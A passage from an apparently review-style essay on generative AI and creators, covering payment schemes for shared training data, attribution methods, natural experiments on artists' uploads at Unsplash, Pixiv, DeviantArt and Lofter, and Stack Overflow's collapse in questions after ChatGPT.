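Here *x*ᵢ is the quality of the creator's own work, *X* is the total quality of all human work, *S* is the total quality of what other creators share, and *a* is how effectively the AI turns shared work into its own work. If there are 20 equal creators and none is sharing yet, at least one will accept any offer above 5%.

The next table applies their formulas to those 20 creators when *f* is 10% and *a* is 0.5. It shows one creator's revenue, scaled so that each creator earns 100 if nobody shares.

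| | The other 19 withhold | The other 19 share |
|---|---|---|
| This creator withholds | 100 | 68 |
| This creator shares | 102 | 70 |

Each creator does slightly better by sharing, whatever the others do, so all 20 share and each ends up with 70. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which everyone's best individual choice leaves them all worse off. Unanimous consent to such a scheme would therefore not be evidence that creators benefit from it.

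A creator who produces half of all the quality on the platform would at first demand more than 50% of the AI revenue, because a stronger AI would take so much of their audience. But smaller creators accept first, and their work improves the AI whether or not the largest creator agrees. With *a* = 0.5 and everyone else sharing, the largest creator's threshold falls to 40%. Thresholds start lower if the AI already has older data.

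Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that everyone shares if the platform passes on all its AI revenue. For a common family of cost functions, they prove that a small fraction of that revenue is enough once there are many creators. When creators are identical, a larger fraction always raises the total quality of human work. The following figures use their default settings for 20 identical creators and are scaled so that each outcome equals 100 when nobody shares.

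| AI revenue passed on | Quality of human work | Creators' net gain | Human and AI quality combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 47 | 90 |
| 50% | 77 | 68 | 116 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 150 |

Creators produce better work when a platform pays them more, but in this model payment never raises quality above the level they would have reached without the AI. At 50%, users have more good material in total, even though creators work and earn less.

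These results change considerably if the model assumes that AI-made content also attracts users. With the same settings, passing on about 17% of AI revenue then keeps human quality where it was, and passing on more raises it.

The platform won't necessarily choose the fraction that is best for creators. When the AI is weak, the platform's most profitable offer is close to the lowest one that everyone will accept. A platform with a stronger AI gains more from better human work, so it passes on a larger fraction. If *a* is 5 instead of 0.5, a good choice for the platform is 44%, according to a formula in the paper. But the quality of human work would still be about 59% lower than without the AI, because the stronger AI takes so much more of the audience.

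### A bonus for works that earn enough

*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* proposes a scheme that a platform can run even if it can't tell which works people made by hand. The platform pays a fixed bonus for every work whose ordinary revenue reaches a threshold, however its creator made it.

In the model, works differ in kind but not in quality. Each creator makes one work, either by hand at a fixed cost or with an AI system at no cost. A handmade work matches its creator's taste, and creators' tastes have the same distribution as the audience's. An AI-made work is a random draw from the AI's own mix of kinds. A work earns more when its kind is scarce relative to demand, so the bonus rewards people for making the kinds of work the AI underproduces.

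No bonus of this sort can fully restore the original mix of works if the AI's mix is different. Suppose one did. Supply would match demand, so every work would earn the same revenue, and the bonus would go either to all of them or to none. Creators would then earn as much using the AI as working by hand, without the cost of working by hand. They would all switch to the AI, and the platform would end up with the AI's mix, which contradicts the assumption that the bonus restored the original one.

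The paper's simplest example shows what the bonus can do instead. Audiences want two kinds of work equally, but the AI produces one only 10% of the time. Making a work by hand costs 0.15, and the platform keeps 85% of revenue. Solving the paper's equations for this case gives these results.

| Bonus | Neglected kind's share of all works | Works made by hand | Platform's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
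| None | 14% | 5% | 0.78 |
| 0.09, the most profitable | 28% | 20% | 0.80 |
| About 0.17 | Almost 50% | 44% | 0.77 |

The platform can get as close as it likes to the original mix, but doing so costs more than it brings in, and the AI still makes over half the works. At the most profitable bonus, about 29% of the money goes to AI-made works that happen to be of the neglected kind.

If the AI produced the neglected kind of work 20% of the time, the platform would do best to pay creators nothing and let everyone use the AI. Audiences would still get far less of that kind of work than they want. So a platform that cares only about profit may stop paying creators as AI improves, even though some of the shortage remains.

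The long-run case for a bonus is somewhat stronger. In a simulation of ten rounds, each new AI system trained on what the platform had offered in the previous round. Without a bonus, the AI's output drifted towards a kind of work that few people wanted. The best bonus tested raised the platform's total profit by about 8%.

The impossibility result covers bonuses that depend only on revenue. A platform that knew which kinds of work the AI system underproduces could pay for those kinds directly, and in the two-kind example this could restore the original mix exactly. But the platform would need to know how often the AI system produces each kind, which according to the paper is as hard as building a reliable AI detector. The paper's model also leaves out differences in effort among people who work by hand, so the scheme could bring back handmade works without getting creators to put more care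 into them.

### Bargaining as a group

Platforms design the first three schemes and can adjust them in their own interest. The data intermediary that Dai and colleagues propose would instead bargain with an AI firm on behalf of all creators at once, to counter the firm's power over the price.

The intermediary uses a *two-part tariff*, which is a price per unit of effort plus a fixed sum. The unit price equals what one more unit of effort would add to the AI model when everyone works at the ideal level, so each creator chooses that level. But unit prices alone could make the firm unwilling to take part. If all creators were fully original, the firm would pay exactly what their work was worth to it and have nothing left to cover the intermediary's running costs. The fixed sums prevent this by moving money between the parties without changing what extra effort earns.

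In the earlier market with one original creator and 100 imitators, the ideal effort is 1 for the original creator and 0.04 for each imitator. At those efforts, the original creator adds 1 to the AI model's precision and the imitators together add 0.8.

To divide the proceeds, the intermediary needs a measure of each person's contribution. One candidate is how much precision the model would lose if that person left. For the 100 imitators, these losses total only about 0.16, which leaves most of their joint contribution of 0.8 unassigned.

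Dai and colleagues instead use weights inspired by the *Aumann–Shapley value*. The method raises everyone's effort proportionally from zero to its final level and credits each creator with what their effort adds along the way. Early units of effort add much more than later ones, and each imitator gets an equal share of both. Each imitator's credit is therefore 0.008, and the credits add up to exactly 0.8. Subtracting the cost of effort leaves a net contribution of 0.5 for the original creator and 0.0072 for each imitator. The creators divide their share of the gains in proportion to these net contributions.

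The table compares a single dominant buyer with an intermediary that has equal bargaining power. For simplicity, the intermediary has no running costs, and nobody has another source of income.

| | Single buyer | Intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| Original creator's effort | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Original creator's net gain | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Each imitator's effort | 0.030 | 0.040 |
| Each imitator's net gain | 0.0005 | 0.0036 |
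| AI firm's profit | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Total gain | 1.08 | 1.22 |

Effort reaches the ideal level and the total gain rises by about 13%. Dai and colleagues prove that the tariff works this way whenever ideal effort creates a gain for the parties to share. In this example, the fixed sums favour the imitators. The original creator earns 1 from the unit price and gives back 0.25 as a fixed sum, while each imitator receives a small subsidy. The creator's net gain doubles, but an imitator's rises almost eightfold.

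The AI firm loses a third of its profit, so it would rather keep buying from creators one by one. If it can, the two sides bargain only over the extra 0.14 that better effort creates. Effort still reaches the ideal level, but the original creator's net gain rises only to about 0.15. So whether membership is compulsory could greatly affect creators' incomes, even if it doesn't change their effort. Dai and colleagues leave open whether creators would join voluntarily or the law would have to require it.

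### Measuring who contributed what

The calculation above is easy because the formula for precision is known. With a real AI model, someone has to estimate each creator's contribution. *AME* (2026), which proposes its own method for dividing credit, notes that paying by volume of data is simple but ignores differences in the data's value. It calls the *Shapley value* the gold standard. That value is the average of what a contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could join.

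Data Shapley applies the Shapley value to training data. Computing it exactly requires training a model on every possible combination of contributors' data and measuring each model's performance. With 20 contributors, that means more than a million combinations. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* therefore considers the method practical only for dividing revenue among a few large suppliers, although researchers have reduced the computation it requires.

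Other methods, such as TRAK and DataInf, estimate from an already trained model how strongly each piece of data affected it. They are much faster, but researchers disagree about whether the estimates are valid for very large models. Even an accurate estimate would measure an effect on the model's output or error rate, and someone would still have to decide how much money that effect is worth.

Errors in the scores also weaken incentives. A songwriter whose payment depends mostly on luck gains little by writing a better song, and one who dislikes risk may prefer other work. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) accounts for these errors in a payment scheme for AI-generated music. It suggests scoring each creator's whole catalogue instead of each song, since the catalogue determines who gets paid. If errors for individual songs were independent, averaging over 100 songs would reduce the error to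 a tenth of that for a single song.

In that model, both creators and the AI platform can benefit from more precise scores. When several platforms compete, the leading one has the most reason to make scores more precise, because that widens its lead. But a platform still has an interest in scores that reduce what it pays creators.

*Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) shows that AI firms could act on this interest without breaking the rules. A firm can train its model further on authors' works, make the model partly forget copyright-free material, or do both. This can extract more value from the authors' works while shifting measured credit, and hence payment, towards copyright-free data. These steps work against widely used attribution methods, including TRAK, and the firm doesn't need to know which method will determine the payments.

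This is probably because such methods depend partly on how much a model would still change if it trained on a text again. Once the model has absorbed a novel thoroughly, more training on it changes the model little, so the novel may get a low score. An honest auditor would not fully solve this problem, because the auditor would correctly score a model that the firm had already changed. The payment rule would have to make such changes unprofitable.

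### Mass uploads and missing information

Payment by volume has a more obvious weakness, which is that it rewards mass uploads of AI-made work. Suppose a fund divides its money equally among 1,000 handmade pictures, and one person uploads 9,000 AI-made ones. That person then takes 90% of the money, and the fund has paid for material that may harm future AI models. Excluding AI-made work requires reliable detection, but detectors often fail on output from unfamiliar systems or on edited files. Taking a screenshot can also remove some labels that AI companies attach to their images.

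Provisional allocation offers partial protection against people who open extra accounts to collect more money. Ohayon and colleagues prove that any smooth rule meeting five conditions must have the form *p*ᵢ*Q*ᵢ, and one of those conditions is that nobody gains by splitting their quality across several accounts. But the rule takes the list of creators as given, so if every new account got its own share, someone could still profit by opening hundreds of them.

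A revenue threshold filters out spam but is less effective against AI-made works that people want, since each free upload is another chance at a bonus. This problem doesn't arise in the model, which allows each creator only one work. On a real platform, a flood of uploads might push revenue in a popular niche below the threshold, and creators who work there by hand would lose the bonus too.

The designs also differ in how much private information they need. A platform can observe revenue directly and find a good threshold by experiment. The data intermediary needs the most information, because it must know everyone's costs, effort, originality and income from other sources. Creators would have reasons to mislead it. In the example, the unit price is 25 times as high for original work as for imitative work, so an imitator could gain a lot by passing as original. A creator who exaggerated other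 job offers would receive a larger fixed sum. Dai and colleagues describe their full-information case as a benchmark, not a finished policy.

### The intermediary's own power

A body strong enough to bargain with the largest AI firms could also misuse its position. Dai and colleagues assume a regulated intermediary that breaks even and follows the payment formula. A private intermediary might keep part of the money or favour its managers' interests over its members'.

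The collective's members also have conflicting interests. In the example, each imitator would net about 0.006 if all 101 creators split their gains equally, compared with 0.0036 under the formula, and the imitators could outvote the original creator 100 to 1. But an equal split would leave the original creator with far less than the 0.125 available from the single buyer. The original creator would then have good reason to quit the collective if the firm were still willing to buy directly.

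Dai and colleagues point out that collective bargaining by creators would probably require an exemption from US antitrust law. Existing copyright schemes for broadcasting and recorded music generally include one. Those schemes mainly save buyers and sellers from making thousands of separate deals, whereas the proposed intermediary would deliberately raise the price a dominant buyer pays.

Somebody must also set that price. For now, an intermediary can use what readers and other customers pay for similar work as a guide. If creators start to produce mainly for AI training, that guide will disappear, and the price will depend on the intermediary's estimate of what each work adds. If the estimate is too low, creators will have the same weak incentives as they would under a dominant buyer. AI firms could buy less data if it is too high, and smaller firms would probably be the first to stop buying.

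## Do artists produce less, and is copying the reason?

All the payment schemes above are based on the idea that creators make less when AI reuses their work. Researchers have tested this idea on visual artists in four natural experiments, in which an event affected some artists more than others. Artists uploaded fewer pictures in all four. Why they did so is much less clear, and the reason affects which remedy could work.

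"Copying" covers two complaints. An AI firm may train on an artist's pictures, which the artist may resent even if nothing the model produces competes with their work. Or people may use AI to make pictures that win over the artist's audience, whether or not the model trained on that artist's work. Economists call it *crowd-out* when AI-made work reduces the amount of human-made work in this way. A right to refuse training addresses the first complaint but does little about crowd-out. Artists may also react to what they infer about their future on a website when it embraces AI.

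### Unsplash: training without a rival

In the summer of 2020, the stock-photo site Unsplash released 25,000 of its users' images as a dataset for AI research and allowed commercial use. Good image generators did not exist yet. Stable Diffusion, one of the first that anyone could use freely, came out in August 2022. So the photographers in the dataset had not lost any audience to AI. They had not lost sales on the site either, because they already let people use their pictures for free.

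*Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared 8,298 users whose images were in the dataset with 3,754 whose images were not. Uploads by the first group fell by 38% relative to the second. Account closures differed by only about one percentage point, so most of the fall probably came from people who stayed and posted less. Professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs, and so did users with several images in the dataset. This is the best evidence that artists object to training itself.

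The reaction grew after August 2022, when photographers did face competition from AI. But both groups faced the same image generators, and a few pictures among 25,000 would hardly have helped a model imitate a particular photographer. Perhaps being in the dataset bothered people more once they saw what such datasets could lead to. Some of the later fall may also come from photographers moving their work to Unsplash+, the site's paid service.

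Photographers who give pictures away get little in return except exposure, so they lose almost nothing by stopping. The 38% therefore shows how readily people stop giving work away. Someone who earns a living from uploads might be just as angry but keep uploading.

### Pixiv: a rival from outside

Pixiv is the largest site for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation. On 3 October 2022, an American company launched the NovelAI image generator, which was unusually good at this style and cost as little as $10 a month. By November, about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, but only 4% of new comics were. A comic character has to look the same in every panel, and the generator could not produce that consistency.

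Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, used this difference to compare 674,668 illustrators with 59,887 comic artists. Over the next six months, illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to comic artists', or by 11.3% excluding AI-made posts. Fewer than 0.5% of these established artists had switched to making mostly AI pictures.

An AI firm can train on comics as easily as on illustrations, so comic artists had similar reasons to resent training. Subtracting the change in their output from the change in illustrators' output should remove much of the reaction to training and leave mostly the effect of competition, which makes Pixiv the natural counterpart to Unsplash.

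Viewers did turn away from human illustrators, whose illustrations each gained about 30% fewer new bookmarks a month, relative to comics. Bookmarks matter to artists because many use free posts to find people who will pay for subscriptions, books or commissions. In the simple model where effort equals its return, a 30% loss would reduce effort by 30%, but uploads fell by only about 10%. Bookmarks may be a poor guide to income, or artists may have needed longer than six months to adjust. Many may also draw mainly because they like drawing.

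Most pictures on Pixiv show characters from existing franchises, such as Pokémon or the video game Genshin Impact. For each franchise, Kim and colleagues divided the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. The ratio ranged from almost zero to about 0.6. Bookmarks fell much more in franchises where this ratio was high. Uploads fell more there too, but chance could plausibly explain this (p = 0.075).

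If the estimate is right, going from no AI pictures to a ratio of 0.6 would lower uploads by about 8%. That is less than the average fall across all illustrators, so AI pictures from an artist's own franchise cannot explain the whole decline. Viewers may also have moved to AI pictures of other characters, or illustrators in general may have become discouraged.

### Did money make a difference on Pixiv?

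Commercial illustrators, who link to shops or paid subscriptions in most of their posts, appear to have cut back more. Their uploads fell by 14.3%, compared with 9.4% for other illustrators. This difference depends heavily on the comparison group, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that lost income drives the decline. The next table uses Kim and colleagues' estimates to compare everyone with the same group, comic artists who weren't selling anything.

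| Group | Change in uploads relative to non-commercial comic artists |
|---|---|
| Non-commercial illustrators | −9% |
| Commercial illustrators | −4% |
| Commercial comic artists | +12% |

Commercial illustrators cut back less than other illustrators. The 14.3% figure comes from comparing them with commercial comic artists, who were posting more than before. It is the right figure if commercial illustrators' posting would have increased as much without AI. But comic artists may have had a separate reason to advertise. In August 2022, Japan's biggest fair for self-published comics held its first summer edition since the pandemic break, and Kim and colleagues think this led comic artists to post more that month. If fairs kept recovering over the winter, artists with books to sell would have gained most.

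Kim and colleagues also count each artist only from their first post in the data to their last, so someone who quit in October 2022 drops out from then on instead of counting as posting nothing. The 10.1% is therefore a slowdown among people who kept posting. It understates the total fall if illustrators quit more often than comic artists.

The 1% of illustrators who had posted the most before the launch posted about 15% less after it, while the less active half posted about 7% more. Kim and colleagues speculate that beginners used AI for sketches or finishing touches. They also think this pattern explains why studies of prominent artists find larger drops. It probably explains only part of the difference, since even the top 1% on Pixiv cut back much less than the Unsplash photographers did.

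Some illustrators changed what they posted. Tags are short labels, such as "black hair", that help viewers find a picture. The 15% of illustrators who had relied most on tags that AI users favoured reduced their share of such tags by 2.8 percentage points relative to other illustrators, from about 20%. Illustrators who drew the franchises that attracted the most AI pictures also spread their work over slightly more franchises. This resembles the move to niche topics in Yao and colleagues' simulations.

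The evidence on tags is the weaker of the two. People who stand out for using certain tags tend to drift back towards the average anyway. Changing a tag also takes only seconds, and the drawing itself may stay the same.

The total number of illustrations on Pixiv could still grow while human artists uploaded less, because newcomers who used AI uploaded about 15 a month, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators. If human illustrations fell by 11% and AI illustrations made up 22% of the new total, Pixiv ended up with about 14% more illustrations than before. Whether viewers were better off depends on how much they liked the additional ones. Recent AI illustrations got 63 bookmarks a month on average, compared with 75 for recent human ones.

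### DeviantArt: both causes at once

In November 2022, the art-sharing site DeviantArt launched the image generator DreamUp and made its users' artworks available for AI training by default. According to Artnet News' *DeviantArt's New A.I. Generator Angers Artists*, protests forced the site to change its terms within hours. Many artists closed their accounts or stopped posting.

*Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) compared 4,388 digital artists with 559 craft artists, who post photographs of handmade items such as jewellery, dolls and woodwork. All of them had been featured on the site before 2021, and none labelled any work as AI-made. After the launch, digital artists published 21% fewer works a month than if they had followed the craft artists' trend. With a different statistical model, the estimated fall is 12%, which could be due to chance. But the data leave out artists who had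 already deleted their accounts, so the true fall may be larger.

The launch combined a rival tool with the use of artists' work for training, so a fall in uploads could come from either. It could also come from Midjourney, DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion and NovelAI, which had all become widely available in the previous four months and threatened digital artists more than woodworkers.

The comparison with craft artists doesn't separate the causes either. DeviantArt made photographs of their work available for training too, so subtracting their change removes some of the reaction to training. But a jeweller loses little if AI can produce a picture of a necklace. The remaining 21% reflects the extra alarm of people whose product is the picture, and that alarm could be about training, competition or both.

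Artists may also have misunderstood what the default setting did. Synthedia's *Deviant Art Bans AI Models from Using Website Images* describes DreamUp as a version of Stable Diffusion trained on LAION, a dataset of images from across the web. DreamUp could therefore already imitate images in that dataset, and a new setting on DeviantArt could affect only later training. The setting may still have driven the reaction, because artists would have responded to what they believed it did.

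Lin considers worry about training the more likely cause because digital artists show little sign of having lost their audience. Views and downloads per work did not clearly change, nor did prices among 252 artists who sold high-resolution downloads. But these estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for views, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, runs from a 24% fall to a 37% rise, so a loss as large as the one in Pixiv bookmarks looks unlikely, but a loss of a fifth is quite possible.

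Lin notes that artists may also withhold pictures before losing any of their audience, because they expect AI to imitate them later. Such an artist objects to training largely out of fear of competition, so no comparison of upload counts could separate the objection from the fear.

About 11% of the artists in Lin's full sample used AI. The 539 established artists among them published 55% to 60% more after the launch. They had already been unusually productive, so a 55% rise comes to about 1,560 extra works a month. The 4,388 other digital artists published 21% less, or about 1,320 fewer works a month, so the two groups together may have published slightly more than before. The 55% estimate is less reliable than the 21% estimate because artists chose whether to adopt AI, and those who did may have been about to publish more anyway.

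### Lofter: a tool that lasted two days

On 6 March 2023, the Chinese creative site Lofter launched an AI tool that generated profile pictures. Artists protested that it would exploit their work. Lofter replied that the training data came from open-source databases and promised 10,000 yuan (about $1,440) for each work the tool copied, according to RADII's *Creatives in China Are Pissed About Lofter's A.I. Art Generator*. Two days after the launch, Lofter said it had taken the tool offline.

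Huang, Fu and Ghose (2026), in *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, found that creators' activity fell anyway. The tool launched for everyone on Lofter at the same time, so there was no unaffected group on the site. The researchers instead compared creators who had been on the site for the same length of time. For instance, they compared people who were in their thirteenth month when the tool appeared with people who had reached their thirteenth month three to seven months earlier.

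The Marketing Science Institute's *Adopt AI Too Fast, Lose Your Best Creators* (2026), which summarises a talk by Fu, puts the fall in uploads at more than 15%, but the size depends heavily on the method. The 15% figure comes from averaging the logarithm of one plus each person's uploads, and most people on Lofter post nothing in a typical month. When Huang and colleagues modelled the number of works directly, uploads were 23% lower in the first month and about 45% lower in the second and third. The second method gives much more weight to prolific creators, and the most popular creators cut back most.

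The decline lasted at least six months, but the tool was gone after two days, so it cannot have been taking artists' audience all that time. Huang and colleagues argue that artists reacted because they took the launch as a sign that Lofter saw a future for AI art and might not stand by the people who drew by hand. The analysis of creators' complaints fits this interpretation, since only 7% were about the tool itself. The rest expressed wider worries about replacement, poor quality and copyright.

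But artists would have made much the same complaints if they had become more afraid of AI in general that month. Midjourney released a much better version of its generator nine days after Lofter's launch, and the comparison group was observed months earlier, so it could not have reacted to that release. The strongest evidence against this explanation is that activity rose on Graffiti Kingdom, another Chinese art site, which had banned AI art two weeks before Lofter's launch. A general rise in fear should have reduced uploads on both sites, unless artists were moving from Lofter to Graffiti Kingdom.

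Signalling could also explain some of the other results. Unsplash and DeviantArt, like Lofter, chose to involve themselves with AI, and their users may have felt betrayed. Uploads fell least on Pixiv, where the tool came from an outside company. The four studies cover very different artists, so this pattern is only suggestive, but it does mean that the falls on the other three platforms can't be attributed to AI copying alone.

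Even when artists react to a signal, they are partly reacting to copying they expect. An artist who believes that a site will soon fill up with AI pictures has a reason to leave before anyone has copied anything.

### Stopping work or only stopping there

An artist who leaves one site may still be drawing. To check, Lin looked at 1,467 of the DeviantArt artists who also had professional or business accounts on Instagram. These are the estimated changes for digital artists relative to craft artists.

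| Site | Works a month before the launch | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeviantArt | 1.6 | −24% | −42% to 0% |
| Instagram | 3.3 | −6% | −18% to +8% |

Lin concludes that artists hid work from DeviantArt but made as much as before. This is a reasonable best guess, but the Instagram data can't establish it. The fall on DeviantArt was about 0.38 works a month. If artists never made those works, and would otherwise have posted all of them on Instagram too, Instagram posts would have fallen by about 11%, which is well inside the interval. So the data are also compatible with a real drop in production.

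Lin also tested whether artists were keeping their best pictures off DeviantArt. Before the launch, works that digital artists posted on both sites got about 9% more Instagram likes than works they posted only on Instagram, which suggests that artists chose their better work for DeviantArt. This gap didn't clearly change afterwards. Artists of different standing also cut back by similar amounts. So although artists posted less on DeviantArt, the quality of what they still posted there did not noticeably fall.

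The other studies provide less evidence on this question. Peukert and colleagues examined the Instagram accounts of 1,084 Unsplash users but had only the last 20 posts from each, which covers less than three weeks for someone who posts daily. On Lofter, people who also used other sites cut back more, as would be expected if some of them moved their work elsewhere.

Kim and colleagues could not see what Pixiv artists posted on other sites. This matters most for artists who earn money, because they could work as hard as before but put more of their drawings behind a paid subscription. Their audience and people learning to draw would then have less free work to look at.

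If artists only hide their work, shared data shrinks but they still make art, and a promise not to train on it might persuade them to share it again. The loss is larger, and would be much harder to reverse, if they stop making art.

### Why uploads are not effort

All four studies measure output on one site, and effort may have moved in the opposite direction. Suppose an illustrator used to post ten pictures a month and spend four hours on each. To stand out from AI art, she now posts nine and spends five hours on each. Her output has fallen by 10%, as on Pixiv, but her working time has risen from 40 hours a month to 45.

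Illustrators can also put in less effort without uploading less, by letting AI produce the first sketch. Pixiv's labels identify AI-made pictures but can miss this kind of help.

Photographers often have years of unpublished pictures, so they may stop uploading to Unsplash while taking as many photographs as ever, or upload steadily for months without picking up a camera. Pictures also vary enormously in the effort they take, but a snapshot from a walk and a picture that required a week's trip each count as one upload.

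Some drawing programs record how long an artist spends on each file. If artists agreed to share those records, researchers could measure effort much better than by counting uploads, though the records would miss time spent thinking and practicing away from the screen.

### The study that would settle it

Separating the effect of AI training from the effect of competition with AI pictures would take an experiment in which a large art site varied the two independently. The site would promise a randomly chosen half of its artists that no AI firm it dealt with would train on their work, and truthfully tell the other half that firms would. It would also randomly choose half of its subjects, such as particular franchises, and move AI pictures of them to a separate page. This would produce four groups of artists, which would differ in whether AI firms trained on their work and whether AI pictures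 appeared beside it. All four groups would be on the same site, so they would receive the same signal about its general attitude to AI.

Researchers should assign artists to groups at random rather than let them choose. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) point out in *Opting In?* that people who consent to AI training may differ from those who don't, so a comparison between them could reflect who chose to consent. They add that telling people about training may itself change their behaviour. That change is part of what this experiment is meant to measure, and random assignment would make it possible to do so.

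The experiment would have to be large. Monthly uploads on Pixiv average 1.56 per illustrator, with a standard deviation of 4.3. With that much variation, a comparison using a single month of data would need about 12,000 artists in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference. Following artists for a year and adjusting for their earlier habits would reduce that number. The test of competition would probably need more artists, because everyone who draws the same franchise would get the same treatment.

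To tell whether copying makes artists produce less, researchers would need more than uploads to one site. They would need working hours from drawing software, finished pictures from every site an artist uses, including paid ones, and ratings from judges who don't know which group an artist belongs to. They would also have to follow artists who quit instead of dropping them from the data, and continue for several years, because an artist with rent to pay may take a while to change careers.

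If artists worked fewer hours when AI firms could train on their work, whether or not AI pictures appeared beside theirs, a right to refuse training would address the cause. If they worked fewer hours only where AI pictures competed for the same viewers, that right would do little, and putting AI pictures on separate pages or giving artists a share of AI revenue would be more promising. If artists uploaded less but worked as many hours as before, they would still be making the work but withholding it.

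## Do contributors to public knowledge withdraw?

An AI system can take an illustrator's audience by producing a rival picture, but it affects people who answer questions online by reducing the number of questions they receive. A programmer who asks a chatbot why a loop never ends doesn't post the question for a volunteer to answer. The number of answers can therefore fall sharply even if every expert is as willing to help as before. Most people who answer are unpaid, so they have little income to lose, but they lose readers, thanks and standing among their peers.

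### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Stack Overflow is the largest question-and-answer site for programmers. Anyone can read it, users vote posts up or down, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. ChatGPT, which came out on 30 November 2022, could answer many of the same questions within seconds.

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, made an early causal estimate of ChatGPT's effect on posting to Stack Overflow. They compared weekly posts there with those on four sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. Two were the Russian version of Stack Overflow and a Chinese equivalent, since ChatGPT was officially unavailable in both countries. The other two were forums for mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT did badly at the time. Over six months, posts on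 Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% relative to the other sites, and the gap had reached about 25% by the end of April 2023.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call the 25% a lower bound, because some people on the comparison sites must have turned to ChatGPT too. This assumes that nothing else reduced posting on Stack Overflow in particular. Technology firms laid off many programmers that winter, for example, which could have reduced questions about programming but not about mathematics. But posts fell most for widely used languages such as Python and JavaScript, for which ChatGPT had the most training material, and it is not obvious why layoffs would produce that pattern.

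Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, compared Stack Overflow with itself a year earlier and also found a marked drop in questions. They estimate that the site lost about a million visitors a day, or 12%, relative to the number predicted from traffic to other popular websites. Programming communities on Reddit showed no decline over the same months, which is further evidence against layoffs as the explanation.

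Early evidence on post quality is mixed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no clear change in the votes posts received in their first five weeks. In slides about their study, Burtch and colleagues report that answers became more likely to receive more downvotes than upvotes.

### A decline that was already under way

Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. The marketing news site PPC Land links this decline to stricter moderation after 2014, which made the site less welcoming to beginners. It cites a 2023 study of 968 posts in which 49% had problems such as being closed, getting no response or being downvoted without explanation.

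After ChatGPT appeared, weekly posts on Stack Overflow dropped from 60,000 to 40,000 in six months, about as much as in the previous two or three years. The fall since then has been far larger. Public data from Stack Exchange, the network Stack Overflow belongs to, show that the site received 207,000 questions in March 2014 and 1,304 in July 2026, according to Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026). *The Ghost Town Graph* (Hermes, 2026) reports that the monthly count was below 1,000 by October.

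The older decline cannot explain numbers that low. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (Helic and Santos, 2025) counts 1.44 million questions in the year to May 2022 and 1.20 million in the following year, the second half of which came after ChatGPT's release. If questions had kept falling at that rate, 16% a year, programmers would have asked about 53,000 in July 2026, roughly forty times the actual number.

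The older problems probably still made the collapse worse. A beginner who expects strangers to close her question has more reason to try a chatbot first, and a friendlier site might have lost fewer people to the same chatbots. It therefore makes little sense to divide the blame into separate shares for moderation and AI.

Stack Overflow disputes predictions that it is dying. In October 2026 its head of community argued that knowledge hasn't vanished just because people now reach it in a different way, as Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reports. This is a fair point about the more than 24 million existing questions, which people and AI systems still use. But people have nearly stopped asking new questions, and the old answers won't cover changes in future versions of software.

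### Easy questions and hard ones

Public knowledge loses little when someone doesn't post a question that already has a good answer. Thousands of people have asked how to reverse a list in Python, and another thread about it would add nothing new. The loss is greater when the question is new or hard, because the public answer might have been the only one.

In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had an AI model rate the difficulty of 54,600 Python questions posted between November 2020 and November 2025. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7%, while advanced ones rose to 54%. The share of basic and intermediate questions fell mainly in popular topics, where AI models had many old answers to learn from. Over the same period, the number of questions across 30 programming languages fell to about 80% below its earlier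 trend.

The next table combines the two results to show how many questions of each kind remained for every 100 expected from the old trend. The percentages alone make it look as if hard questions did well.

| Difficulty | Mix before ChatGPT | Remaining in November 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33 | 1 | −96% |
| Intermediate | 53 | 7 | −87% |
| Advanced | 13 | 11 | about −20% |

So people asked fewer advanced questions too, although that drop was much smaller. The figures are rough because they use the mix of Python questions for all 30 languages. Python also lost more questions than most other languages, so its advanced questions probably fell by more than the figures in the table.

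By the summer of 2026, users had stopped asking most of the advanced questions too. In the year to May 2022, they asked about 120,000 questions a month. If 13% of those were advanced, there were nearly 16,000 advanced questions a month. Even if all 1,304 questions in July 2026 were advanced, that number had fallen by more than 90%. In 2023 it was reasonable to say that people took easy questions to AI and still asked each other the hard ones, but this no longer describes what they do.

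Difficulty is also hard to measure. Han and colleagues checked their AI model against four human raters, who all agreed on only 124 of 324 questions. A separate measure, the number of decision points in posted code, rose by just 5% relative to its trend across 13 languages. Helic and Santos used another automatic rating and found a shift from easy to medium questions in the first six months, with no clear change in hard ones. Questions also grew from about 39 lines to 43.5, but longer questions aren't necessarily harder, since some people may have pasted in code that a chatbot got wrong. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, which PPC Land summarises, about 35% of developers said problems with AI led to at least some of their visits.

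Newness may matter more than difficulty, since an AI model can often solve a hard problem that resembles an old one. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a working paper by Neha Sharma in which the share of previously unseen types of question rose by 8.6 percentage points within four months of ChatGPT's release. As with difficulty, this share could have risen even if the number of such questions fell.

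### Whether experts stopped answering

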